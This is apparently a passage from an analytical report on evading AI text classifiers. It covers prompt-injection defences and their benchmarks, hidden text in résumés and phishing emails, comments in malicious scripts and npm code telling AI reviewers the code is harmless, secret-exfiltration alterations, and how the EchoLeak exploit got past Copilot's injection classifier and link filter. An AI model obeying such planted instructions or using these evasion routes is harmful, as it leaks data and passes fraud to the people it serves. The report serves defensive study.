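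The averages seem to come from one small model, Qwen3 8B without reasoning, because its acceptance rate in another of the paper's tests is also 46.2%. The warning alone cut the average success rate far more for some other models, from 95% to 32% for GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning and from 39% to 12% for GPT-4o mini. The paper reports false rejections for only one set-up, so it is unclear how much of this drop comes from better judgement and how much from greater strictness.

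The wording of the warning probably matters too. On GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the threat to reject cheats only reduced the average attack success rate from 30% to 23%, while Roy and colleagues' simpler warning stopped every attack. The attacks also differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but an instruction to ignore commands is easier for a model to follow than one to work out who is cheating.

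### Checking against something the attacker did not write

InjectDefuser, the defence that Koide and colleagues built for their phishing tests, combines a stronger prompt with two checks outside the prompt. The prompt encloses the web page between markers that are hard to forge because they contain an unpredictable identifier, and it tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence only. It warns the model about claims that a page is for research or training. It also splits the web address into its components so that the model can identify the real domain more easily.

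The first check looks up which company the page appears to represent and gives the model a list of that company's genuine domains. The second checks the format of the model's answer, repairing small errors and treating serious departures from the required format as a possible sign of manipulation.

Each cell in the table gives the rate with the simple prompt, followed by the rate with InjectDefuser.

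| Model | Imitated phishing pages missed | Real phishing sites missed | Legitimate sites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40% → 0.3% | 52% → 9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65% → 26% | 70% → 26% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% → 62% | 78% → 48% | 2.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65% → 37% | 67% → 20% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 missed only 5 of 2,000 imitated pages and was no more likely to flag the 250 ordinary websites than before. Gemma 3 also improved a lot, but it flagged a quarter of the ordinary websites, so part of its improvement came from flagging more sites in general. Llama 4 still missed about half of the real phishing sites. An operator who adds InjectDefuser to a cheap model should not expect GPT-5's results. InjectDefuser took about 3 of the 15 seconds that GPT-5 needed per site, and the extra text cost less than a tenth of a cent.

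The results are for all three parts together. The list of domains is the most interesting part, because the attacker can't add his domain to it, whatever excuse he writes on the page. The list has gaps, since somebody has to keep it up to date. The lookup also starts from the page's title and description, which the attacker writes. The wholesaler already has an equivalent list in its supplier records. A classifier given both the account number on file and the one on the invoice doesn't need to judge whether "purchasing has confirmed our new account" sounds plausible.

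Koide and colleagues tested 25 simple, single messages and did not test attackers who adapt to InjectDefuser, so the 0.3% result applies only to those messages.

### Training on manipulated examples

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples with their correct labels to the training data. The wholesaler could take its old fraud messages, reword them and train the classifier to label the new versions "fraud" as well. But the reworded messages may not resemble what real attackers write.

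Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, compared two ways of making such examples. Their classifier protects an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. It labels each sentence of a text as malicious or harmless before the agent reads it, and the defence deletes the sentences labelled malicious. An attacker has to word a command so that the classifier labels it harmless, which is an ordinary evasion attack on a text classifier.

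The classifier receives two lists of numbers for each sentence *s*ⱼ. One is the embedding φ of the sentence alone. The other shows how much the sentence changes the embedding of the user's request *q* together with the whole text *s*:

$$x_j = \big[\;\phi(s_j),\;\; \phi(q, s) - \phi(q, s_{-j})\;\big]$$

Here *s*₋ⱼ is the text without that sentence. "Transfer the balance" is unremarkable if the user asked for a transfer but suspicious in a restaurant review, and the second list lets the classifier detect this difference.

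For one kind of adversarial training, a language model paraphrased each malicious sentence in seven styles, with up to three versions per style. For the other, nobody wrote any new text. The training program shifted the numbers in *x*ⱼ slightly in the direction that most confused the classifier and kept the label "malicious". This is quick, but the shifted numbers may not correspond to any sentence that a person could write. In both cases a weight α sets how much the manipulated examples count:

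$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{manipulated}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{original}}$$

The researchers then ran a GPT-4o mini agent on two collections of tasks, AgentDojo and the harder AgentDyn. They used fixed attacks as well as an adaptive program that rewrote each command in up to six rounds, learning each time whether it had worked. Before any adversarial training, the comparison with existing defences on AgentDojo looked like this:

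| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 60% | 53% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 45% | 0% | 27% |
| DataFilter, a language model that strips out commands | 64% | 13% | 34% |
| DRIFT, rules and isolation around the agent | 49% | 3% | 6% |
| The new classifier | 58% | 0% | 8% |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through more than a quarter of the adaptive ones, the clearest evidence that testing with fixed attacks alone can understate the risk. The adaptive program, however, did slightly worse than the fixed attacks when there was no defence, and against a detector called PromptLocate it succeeded in 21% of cases, compared with 44% for the fixed attacks. A cautious estimate would use the higher of the two success rates.

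The next table shows the effect of adversarial training. Each cell gives the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack, then the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded.

| Weight α | AgentDojo, paraphrases | AgentDojo, shifted numbers | AgentDyn, paraphrases | AgentDyn, shifted numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 58% / 8.0% | 58% / 8.0% | 37% / 8.6% | 37% / 8.6% |
| 0.005 | 57% / 6.6% | 58% / 6.6% | 27% / 8.3% | 26% / 8.1% |
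| 0.01 | 50% / 3.8% | 49% / 4.2% | 26% / 6.5% | 25% / 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 42% / 0.0% | 44% / 2.1% | 3% / 1.6% | 7% / 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 25% / 0.0% | 44% / 1.9% | 0% / 1.2% | 7% / 2.4% |

The two methods perform almost equally well at low weights, though Liu and colleagues find that paraphrases usually allow slightly more tasks to be completed for the same protection. It is surprising that shifted numbers work at all. If the result holds up, much of the older mathematics for defending image classifiers, including certificates, might apply to this kind of text classifier. Plain paraphrases also helped against a program that optimised against the classifier, which is encouraging because nobody had optimised the paraphrases.

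With this defence, the agent completes fewer tasks, because it can't finish a job if the classifier has deleted a sentence with details it needs. These deletions are false rejections of individual sentences, but the table doesn't show how many harmless sentences were deleted. On AgentDojo, a weight of 0.01 halved the successful attacks and lowered the task completion rate by about 8 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a weight of 0.05 made the agent almost useless, which in itself makes attacks less likely to succeed.

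The drop on AgentDyn from 37% to 27% at the smallest weights may be partly due to chance. The researchers also tested the defence without adversarial training at three thresholds for deleting a sentence. A higher threshold deletes fewer sentences, so the agent should complete more tasks, but it completed 18%, 37% and 23% as the threshold rose. The 37% in the table comes from the middle threshold and looks unusually high.

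The right weight also depends on the kind of work. In the banking tasks, adversarial training made the agent much safer with almost no loss of completed tasks. In the tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it made the agent only modestly safer, and the agent completed many fewer tasks. A company would have to use its own messages to choose the weight for each mailbox.

Like other defences that look for commands, this one would probably miss a false statement, such as a claim that the goods arrived on Tuesday, even if it were well tuned. It also can't remove a command from the middle of a useful sentence without deleting the whole sentence.

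### What model developers report

Developers also train general models to resist injected commands, so an operator who buys access to a recent model gets some protection. Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's comparison from July. The benchmark hides commands in material that an agent processes. A single attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0%. The earlier Opus 4.8 had rates of 0.5% and 5.5%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark was the most resistant, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%.

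If the 15 attempts were independent, a rate of 0.2% per attempt would give about 3.0%, not 2.0%, so repeated attempts against the same target seem to be related.

The security firm Gray Swan runs the benchmark, so Anthropic did not set the test. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on its own browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent test, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

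OpenAI measures resistance mainly with its own attacker, GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes figures from August 2026, in which GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user gives the command. Commands hidden in emails, files or web pages succeeded more often, in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. The wholesaler's fraudster would be using this second kind of attack. These percentages are from OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach at a customer.

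The two companies' figures can't go into one ranking. Of the three versions, Sol was the least resistant in OpenAI's test of hidden commands but the most resistant in the comparison that Schneier reproduces. The choice of test evidently matters as much as the differences between the models.

A model's resistance to attack can depend on where it is used. VentureBeat reports from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, that all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. The coding result alone would therefore have misled a buyer about how the model performs elsewhere.

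All these figures also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 overtook it the following month. Anthropic has since tested the resistance of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of its tests of the model's general conduct that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The same caution applies to the result of zero successes in 129 scenarios.

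These tests count only commands that the model obeyed, which is the larger problem for a text classifier. A model could score 0% and still accept excuses like those that misled GPT-5 in the phishing tests. The scores also do not show whether the model now misreads legitimate requests, which is the trade-off that Hermon and colleagues found. The wholesaler can measure both kinds of error on its own mailbox by mixing a few hundred reworded fraud messages with genuine notices of changed bank details and counting the errors in each group. If the model can also open accounts or send email, limits on its privileges and human approval protect the company even when the label is wrong.

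## Manipulated résumés, emails and scripts found in real use

Unlike in a laboratory test, nobody has a list of the manipulated documents in a real mailbox or pile of job applications, so the only way to learn how often people try to mislead classifiers is to search the documents for traces. The most thorough search covers résumés. For emails and program code, the evidence comes mainly from security vendors, who count the attempts their own products detect.

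### Nearly 200,000 résumés

The estimate that about 1% of résumés contain hidden additions is based on data from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. It gave Zhang and colleagues 196,682 résumés without names or contact details. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matches applicants with jobs, about 5,000 for each month from July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' application databases and date back to July 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. hireEZ has a commercial interest in the subject because it now uses the study's detectors in its product.

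Two detectors look for text that software extracts but a person can't see. The rule-based detector sends GPT-5 only the excerpts its rules flag as suspicious. About 2% of résumés trigger a rule, so checking a résumé costs about a hundredth of a cent on average. The picture-based detector sends GPT-5 an image of every page with all the extracted text and asks which text is missing from the images. It costs over a hundred times as much and takes about 25 seconds per résumé. It sometimes timed out, mainly on very long documents.

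Both detectors produced a result for 62,029 résumés from the matching system. Zhang and colleagues then checked samples by hand.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Real hidden additions among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Picture-based only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The rule-based detector's false alarms were typically decorative text in the background colour or the remains of a watermark. The picture-based detector's false alarms often occurred because GPT-5 misclassified visible text as hidden. After weighting by group size, about 86% of the rule-based detector's flags were correct, compared with about 93% of the picture-based detector's. Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper, rule-based detector for the full count. It flagged 2,030 résumés: 1.19% of those from the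 matching system and 0.91% of those from the employers' databases.

The paper calls this a conservative lower bound, but that is doubtful because the count includes false alarms. If 86% of the flags are correct in both collections, about 1,750 of the 2,030 flagged résumés are real cases, or 0.9% of all the résumés.

The detectors also miss some cases, but it is hard to say how many. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no manipulation, but up to about 3% of all unflagged résumés could still be manipulated. In the matching system's sample, that would mean up to about 1,800 missed cases, in addition to the roughly 720 real cases that the detectors together found. The true share of manipulated résumés in that sample could therefore be anywhere from 1.2% to 4%. Finding none in 1,000 unflagged résumés would have lowered the upper end to about 1.5%.

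General detectors for prompt injection did badly on the same material. In a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden additions, one detector found only 7 of the 100 and another found 5. A third found 87 but also flagged nearly every résumé without them. The test favoured the new detectors, because its 100 positive cases were résumés that both new detectors had already caught. Still, the general detectors' failure makes sense, because a hidden list of programming languages reads the same as a visible one, and a tool that examines only the words can't tell them apart.

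### Did the practice grow?

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that hidden additions have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but in their introduction they describe a peak in 2024 and a slight decline since. The share of résumés with hidden additions in the employers' databases fits the introduction, though the decline was more than slight. The share stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in both halves of 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. If the half-years contain similar numbers of résumés, about 8,700 each, the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

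The matching system's share also fell, from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. That evidence is weaker, because a monthly count of 60 flags among 5,000 résumés can easily vary by 15 either way by chance. Most of the monthly variation between 0.8% and 1.6% could be noise.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the number of manipulated résumés in the matching system by multiplying each month's share by the total number of résumés received. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, reports that this number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025 and describes the trend as accelerating. If the share fell from 1.5% to 1.0% over the same period, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. The sevenfold rise therefore came from growth in the applications that hireEZ handles, while the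 average applicant became less likely to hide text.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that applicants have become more cautious because employers now look for hidden text. Applicants may also have moved to tricks the detectors don't cover, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Applicants were already hiding skills in white text in 2019, when the target was ordinary keyword search, and the share doing so was no higher by late 2025. Much of the 1% may therefore reflect an old habit that has little to do with language models.

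### Few commands, and no hiring outcomes

In the matching system, 90.5% of flagged résumés contained no command, and in the employers' databases 95.7% contained none. About 140 résumés, or one in 1,400 overall, did contain commands. About 60% of the commands combined several known tricks, and none resembled the meaningless strings that laboratory programs optimise against a particular model. The most common hidden content was a list of skills. Some applicants copied the job requirements word for word or added a certificate.

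Zhang and colleagues suggest that applicants prefer such content because screening software often splits a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A hidden skill ends up in the skills field, whereas the software may discard a command that fits no field. This is plausible, but most applicants can't see what their additions achieve, so a trick's popularity is poor evidence that it works. In laboratory tests, hidden keywords were usually the least effective addition.

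Résumé manipulation is spread fairly evenly among applicants. In the matching system, 1.26% of applicants with a master's degree and 1.07% of those with a bachelor's degree had manipulated résumés. The share was about half that among applicants with doctorates, but that figure is based on seven résumés. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants.

The study did not measure how the manipulated résumés affected hiring. The résumés came with no record of who got an interview, and Zhang and colleagues chose not to run them through live screening systems, to avoid harming applicants. In Kingery's article, one of the researchers says that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago, but the study did not test this. Another says that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained hidden text. He adds that people make all the final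 screening decisions at hireEZ.

### One per cent, ten per cent or 41 per cent

Other companies report very different shares. According to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, the hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. The staffing firm ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, or roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. The Independent adds that the 10% covers only résumés that went through ManpowerGroup's new AI system, and that the company says the share among all its résumés is probably in the single digits. A detector that flags any hidden text, including the remains of watermarks, would also report a higher share than a detector that tries to exclude accidental cases.

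The highest figure comes from a survey, Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), in which 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using hidden text to get past AI filters. This figure and the company's 1% measure different things, because someone who tried the trick once counts in the survey even if their next 50 applications were clean. Some respondents may also have been thinking of ordinary keyword-matching. But if most of the 41% hid text regularly, either Greenhouse's software misses nearly all of it or its customers attract unusually honest applicants. The survey more likely overstates the habit. The press release does not indicate that anyone checked the respondents' résumés.

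Evidence that hidden prompts help job applicants is anecdotal. The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé and six from about 30 after adding hidden prompts. Luck alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but she may have changed other things, or applied to different employers at a better time of year. People whose hidden prompts achieved nothing also have little reason to contact a newspaper. A consultant in the same article got five interviews within days but lost at least one opportunity when a recruiter found the hidden text. One recruiter catches an applicant doing this almost every week and rejects every one.

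### Hidden filler in phishing emails

Bertiger and Wescott, who work for the email security vendor Sublime Security, reported in May 2026 that most of the prompt injection they see in email is text salting, which means adding harmless text to a message to mislead a classifier. In one phishing email, a fake warning about a cloud storage account, the sender hid the text of a genuine Adidas newsletter by setting the font size to zero. Another, which looked like a health insurance notice, contained a calm scene from an online novel in nearly the same colour as the background. Bertiger and Wescott put explicit commands at less than 1%, apparently of all the injections they see.

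Sublime's software caught both messages. It flagged the cloud storage message for its suspicious links, urgent wording, imitation of a brand and unknown sender. The newsletter text could not remove any of these signs. In the insurance message, Sublime's AI analyst flagged the irrelevant story as an attempt at evasion. When IT Brew later asked Wescott about the tactic, he said, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases that week.

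A month later, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) described a rarer campaign that Sublime had also caught. The emails invited the reader to open a shared document and led to a page that steals passwords. Below the invitation, after a long blank space, the emails contained a passage disguised as technical data from a web browser. It continued in the first person, as if an AI assistant were describing its own task, and ended by stating that the assistant ignores embedded instructions. Scholten and Filar read this as an attempt to make an AI scanner treat the attacker's words as its own thoughts. Since the passage contains no request to label the message as safe, it may also be text left over from an AI tool that the attacker used to write the email.

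*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, another email security vendor, has also found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. The article gives no figure for how common they are.

### A million attempts

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) has the largest published count of text salting, with more than a million messages detected between April and mid-July 2026. All were part of a campaign that promised rewards, points or gift cards from well-known shops. The senders hid random stories and project notes in each email, using several hiding methods at once in case a filter could undo one of them. Language models can write a different story for each email, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise the campaign by its text.

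The million messages are messages that Barracuda's systems recognised. The company doesn't report how many reached an inbox or how many readers clicked. If its systems catch a share *d* of such messages, then

$$\text{missed} = \text{detected} \times \frac{1-d}{d}$$

A million detections imply about 10,000 missed messages if Barracuda's detection rate is 99%, and a million missed messages if it is 50%. Barracuda doesn't give the rate, and could estimate it only by finding the missed messages some other way.

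A count of detected attacks can easily become a count of successful attacks when others retell it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public database of AI incidents that uses AI-generated summaries. Its entry on the same campaign, *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, states that AI defences fail to detect the threat effectively and classifies the campaign as an incident that has already caused harm. Barracuda reported that it had detected those messages, so anyone who added up the harm in such a database would count a million caught emails as failures of AI security.

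Press reports on a larger campaign also disagree about whether it succeeded. Microsoft (2026) was searching for emails that hide instructions to AI systems in invisible characters. According to The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026), the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million on one day in February, reached about 2.5 million within four days and fell sharply in mid-May. The article describes this as a surge in spam delivered to inboxes. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick* puts the peak at 2.37 million messages a weekday and says that the campaign failed. Each match shows only that an email contained the characters, not that it was delivered.

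Microsoft was looking for instructions to an AI, but ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* reports that the sampled emails contained none. The senders had put invisible characters inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them, the kind of perturbation used in laboratory tests. About 96% of the matches followed a single pattern of loan offers from hundreds of throwaway addresses, so the figure of 2.5 million a day measures one operation's volume rather than how many attackers use the method. ActiveCampaign, the marketing service that relayed the emails, told ITPro that its own checks give such messages the same verdict with or without the characters.

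Some evidence suggests that hidden text can mislead a filter in use. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, a report by Cisco's security research group, shows an English phishing email with hidden French words that apparently confused language detection in Microsoft's filter. Cisco Talos also gave GPT-4o mini two versions of another phishing email, and a short hidden addition changed the model's reading of the email's purpose from requesting action to scheduling a meeting. Neither of these two examples shows that a malicious email reached its target because of the hidden text. Cisco Talos calls the effect of hidden text on email defences "underexplored".

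### Comments addressed to AI reviewers

Cloudflare lets customers run small programs on its servers and uses language models to look for malicious ones. In March 2026, its analysts found scripts for disguising internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless. Comments are notes for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program, but a language model reads them along with the code.

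Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) then describes a test of whether such comments work. The analysts took 100 scripts that Cloudflare's own rules had already blocked, about half of them for phishing, and made 23 versions of each, with between 0 and 1,000 comments in five languages. They asked seven models, which the report doesn't name, whether each version was malicious, in 18,400 calls altogether. (Seven models, 100 scripts and 23 versions would make only 16,100, so the analysts may have run an eighth model or repeated some calls.)

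Detection depended on how much of the file the comments took up. The models detected 67.3% of the scripts without added comments. They detected 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file, 77% when they made up 1% to 10%, and 98% to 99% when they made up more than 25%. Cloudflare concludes that a few discreet assurances help the attacker avoid detection, while a large number make detection more likely.

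The second half of that conclusion is probably right, but file size explains most of the first half. Added comments are roughly the same length in every file, so 20 of them can make up a large part of a small script but less than 1% of a huge one. The group with less than 1% comments therefore contains mostly large files, which the models often missed anyway.

| Size of script | Scripts | Detected without added comments | Detected with 20 comments |
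|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94% | 99% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 71% | 64% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70% | 73% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 18% | 12% |

Without any added comments, the models detected about 51% of the 64 scripts over 100 KB, already below the 53.3% that looks like the effect of comments. Within each size band, adding 20 comments raised or lowered the detection rate by at most about 7 points. Averaged over the seven models, the detection rate was 68% without comments and 67% with 20.

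One of the cheaper models is an exception. Its detection rate on the same scripts fell from 90% to 67% with 20 comments, so file size can't be the reason. A company using that model would have a real problem that it would not see in the average.

File size affected detection far more than persuasive comments did. The models detected only 12% to 18% of scripts over 3 MB, whatever the comments said. Their input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB, so none could read these files in full, and in some cases the malicious lines may have been in the part they never received. Cloudflare adds that the models also overlooked malicious lines they did receive when thousands of harmless lines surrounded them. An attacker can pad a script this way by including a large, legitimate software library, which makes the file look like any other big program.

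The test included no harmless scripts, so it didn't measure how many legitimate programs the models would wrongly block. That matters most for the 99% result, because a model that calls every heavily commented file malicious would also score 99%. Two of the strongest models returned garbled answers at 1,000 comments. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated results by share of comments, although some systems would let a script through after a malformed answer. Cloudflare advises deleting comments before the model reads the code, which would remove the assurances with almost no downside but leave the problem of size.

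Attackers also write instructions to AI reviewers in public code collections. Koi's *Two Years, 17K Downloads* describes a malicious package on npm, a site from which programmers download ready-made JavaScript code. Koi sells software for checking such packages. The package, which had nearly 17,000 downloads, contained a line telling any AI reader to forget what it knew and accept the code as legitimate. A scanner had recognised an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but npm never removed it, and vulnerability databases didn't track the later versions. The latest version's absence from those databases therefore doesn't show that the line worked, and Koi doesn't know whether it ever fooled a tool.

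### The evasions that nobody counts

When a company uses its own filter to count attacks, the count leaves out those that got past the filter. Sublime's software caught every example in the company's blog posts, which is unsurprising because Sublime could not have shown a phishing email that its software mistook for a newsletter unless the recipient reported it. Vendors also have little reason to publicise the missed attacks they learn about later. Cloudflare's test has the same limitation because it used scripts that the company's rules had already blocked, which may be easier to recognise than those the rules missed.

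Such counts are also hard to compare over time, because they depend on both the number of attacks and how well the detector works. Detections of hidden text in résumés have fallen since 2024, which could mean that applicants have given up or that they have found methods the detectors miss. The Star mentions an applicant who hid more than 120 lines of code in the data of his photo, which a tool that compares visible and extracted text would probably miss.

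This bias affects the hireEZ figures less than the vendors' email counts. The detectors in that study checked for hidden text without using the screener's decision, so they would count a hidden list of skills whether or not it had earned the applicant an interview. They do miss applicants who hide text in unusual ways.

Fewer counts start from filters' mistakes. Cisco Talos searched emails that customers had reclassified after the filter got them wrong, and found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. The comparison includes hidden elements with innocent purposes, such as layouts for different screen sizes. The *Phishing Trends Report* from Hoxhunt, a security training vendor, counts phishing emails that got past filters and that employees then reported. The share that looked AI-written rose from between 1% and 4% to 56% in December 2025, then fell to 40% the following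 month. These figures don't measure hidden text, and they are biased because they leave out emails that fooled both the filter and the employee.

A company can estimate how many manipulated messages its classifier misses by checking a random sample of those it let through. In the wholesaler's invented figures, 15 manipulated messages a day get a wrong label. If all 15 are among 3,000 messages labelled "invoice", that is one in 200. A clerk who checks 100 of the 3,000 will probably find none, as Zhang and colleagues found none in their 100 résumés. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the clerk has to check about 600. The clerk also has to compare each account number with the supplier records, because messages that fooled the classifier may well look genuine to a person too.

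## Incident and vulnerability reports: how confidential data can get out

A clerk can catch a false invoice by comparing account numbers before the money leaves, but a leak of confidential data is harder to notice because the company still has its own copy. A wrong label can lead to a leak in three ways. First, an email filter passes a phishing message, and an employee types a password into the fake login page. Second, a filter on outgoing mail marks a confidential price list as harmless and lets it through. Third, a model that reads outsiders' messages also has access to files or tools, and text in a message gets it to use them for the attacker.

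Incident reports describe events that harmed or nearly harmed an organisation. Vulnerability reports describe a flaw, usually one a researcher demonstrated in a test and reported to the vendor before publishing. Most well-known leaks through language models were described in vulnerability reports, although headlines often call them hacks or thefts.

### Stolen passwords

If an email filter passes a phishing message and an employee enters their password, the attacker may be able to open whatever that employee can open. Suppose the filter passes a phishing message to ten people at the wholesaler, and each has a 5% chance of entering a password. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A second login step, such as a code sent to the employee's phone, may still keep the attacker out.

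It is hard to show that a manipulated text caused such a theft. An investigator would need the email, the filter's score for it, and a test of the same email without the manipulation, since the filter might have passed that version too. Few victims would publish all of this, and vendors' counts of phishing emails with hidden text don't record which ones led to a stolen password.

### Filters on outgoing text

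Many companies check outgoing emails and files with data loss prevention software. Older products look for patterns, such as the format of a card number. Some newer ones add language models that identify the type of document. Proofpoint, a vendor of such software, notes that a social security number could appear in a tax document, a patient form or a credit application. It also says that pre-trained classifiers can miss subtle signals and mislabel documents, though it is advertising its newer classifiers as the remedy.

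*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) points out that asking a cloud service whether a document is confidential creates the exposure that the filter should prevent. The system it describes runs on the company's own computers.

The person trying to get past an outgoing filter is usually an employee or an intruder already inside. An employee who plans to take the wholesaler's price list to a competitor can send himself a few altered test documents and see which ones arrive. The invoice fraudster gets no such feedback, so attacks that need many queries are more realistic against an outgoing filter. However, every test leaves a record under the employee's name.

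Tests can overstate how well these filters work. For *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built their test from diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks and had to remove leftover classification markings from the text. A model can learn to look for such markings without learning what makes the content sensitive. It would then score well on marked test documents but let through a sensitive document if somebody had deleted its marking.

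The clearest laboratory evidence on altered text concerns secrets such as passwords and access keys. *PRISM* (2026) compared ten detection methods on secrets rewritten in eight ways, for example by adding spaces or using another character code. The table gives some of the largest drops in detection.

| Filter | How it works | Unaltered secrets detected | Detected after one of the alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
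| TruffleHog | Fixed patterns | 67.6% | Below 10% |
| detect-secrets | Fixed patterns | 98.6% | 4.1% |
| Span Tagger | Trained on examples | 85% | 1.0% |
| GBT Classifier | Trained on examples | 80.8% | 0.5% |
| PRISM | Monitors the model as it writes | 100% | 95.9% |

A language model that judged the finished text was inconsistent, detecting 86% of the secrets after a simple letter-substitution code but only 1% after an alteration that interleaved characters. PRISM is the paper's own method, and its 95.9% result covers eight known alterations. The result does not show how PRISM would perform against a new alteration designed to evade it.

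These results probably don't carry over to whole documents. A password has no meaning, so a filter has little left to recognize once the characters look different, but a reworded price list still contains products and prices. An operator could also hold back any unreadable text, though this would delay legitimate encrypted files.

When an AI agent does the disguising, checking its output may be almost useless. Across 126 simulated cases in *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.518 for such checks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0.918 for a monitor that reads the model's internal numbers.

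The best documented failure of such a guard in a working product involved no attacker. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Copilot Chat, Microsoft's office assistant, summarised emails labelled confidential although customers had set rules against it. Microsoft identified the problem on 21 January 2026. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) attributes the failure to a programming mistake. It also describes a test after the repair, in which Copilot acknowledged finding an email about an invented project but refused to disclose its contents. The emails had been labelled correctly, but the software failed to act on the labels. Copilot answers from material that the employee asking can already open, so most of the summaries probably reached people who could have read the emails anyway.

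There seems to be no public report of a theft in which somebody got a document past a language-model filter by disguising it. Perhaps this rarely happens, since an employee can photograph a screen instead. But a successful evasion would leave only a log entry marking the document as harmless, so nobody would have a reason to investigate.

### EchoLeak: a stranger's email in Microsoft 365 Copilot

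Much better documentation exists for models that read outside text and also have access to data. When an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, it searches the employee's emails, files and chats for relevant passages and puts them into the model's prompt. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential contract. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells protection for AI systems, found a way to exploit this and named it EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

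Anyone could send the email, and the victim did not have to open it or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, and the researchers made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many everyday topics. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Copilot retrieved the email in response to questions on various topics, but Ravia gives no success rate. Copilot could reach the victim's mailbox, cloud storage, internal websites and Teams chats, and the attack could have leaked anything that Copilot had loaded into its prompt.

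Microsoft uses a text classifier to keep injected commands from reaching Copilot's model, so the attack began with an evasion in the strict sense. To get past the classifier, the researchers worded the email as a request to its human reader. They also wrote the outgoing link in a form that Copilot's link filter did not recognise, and routed it through a web service that Microsoft trusted. The link filter had the same weakness that *PRISM* measured in tools that search for fixed patterns.

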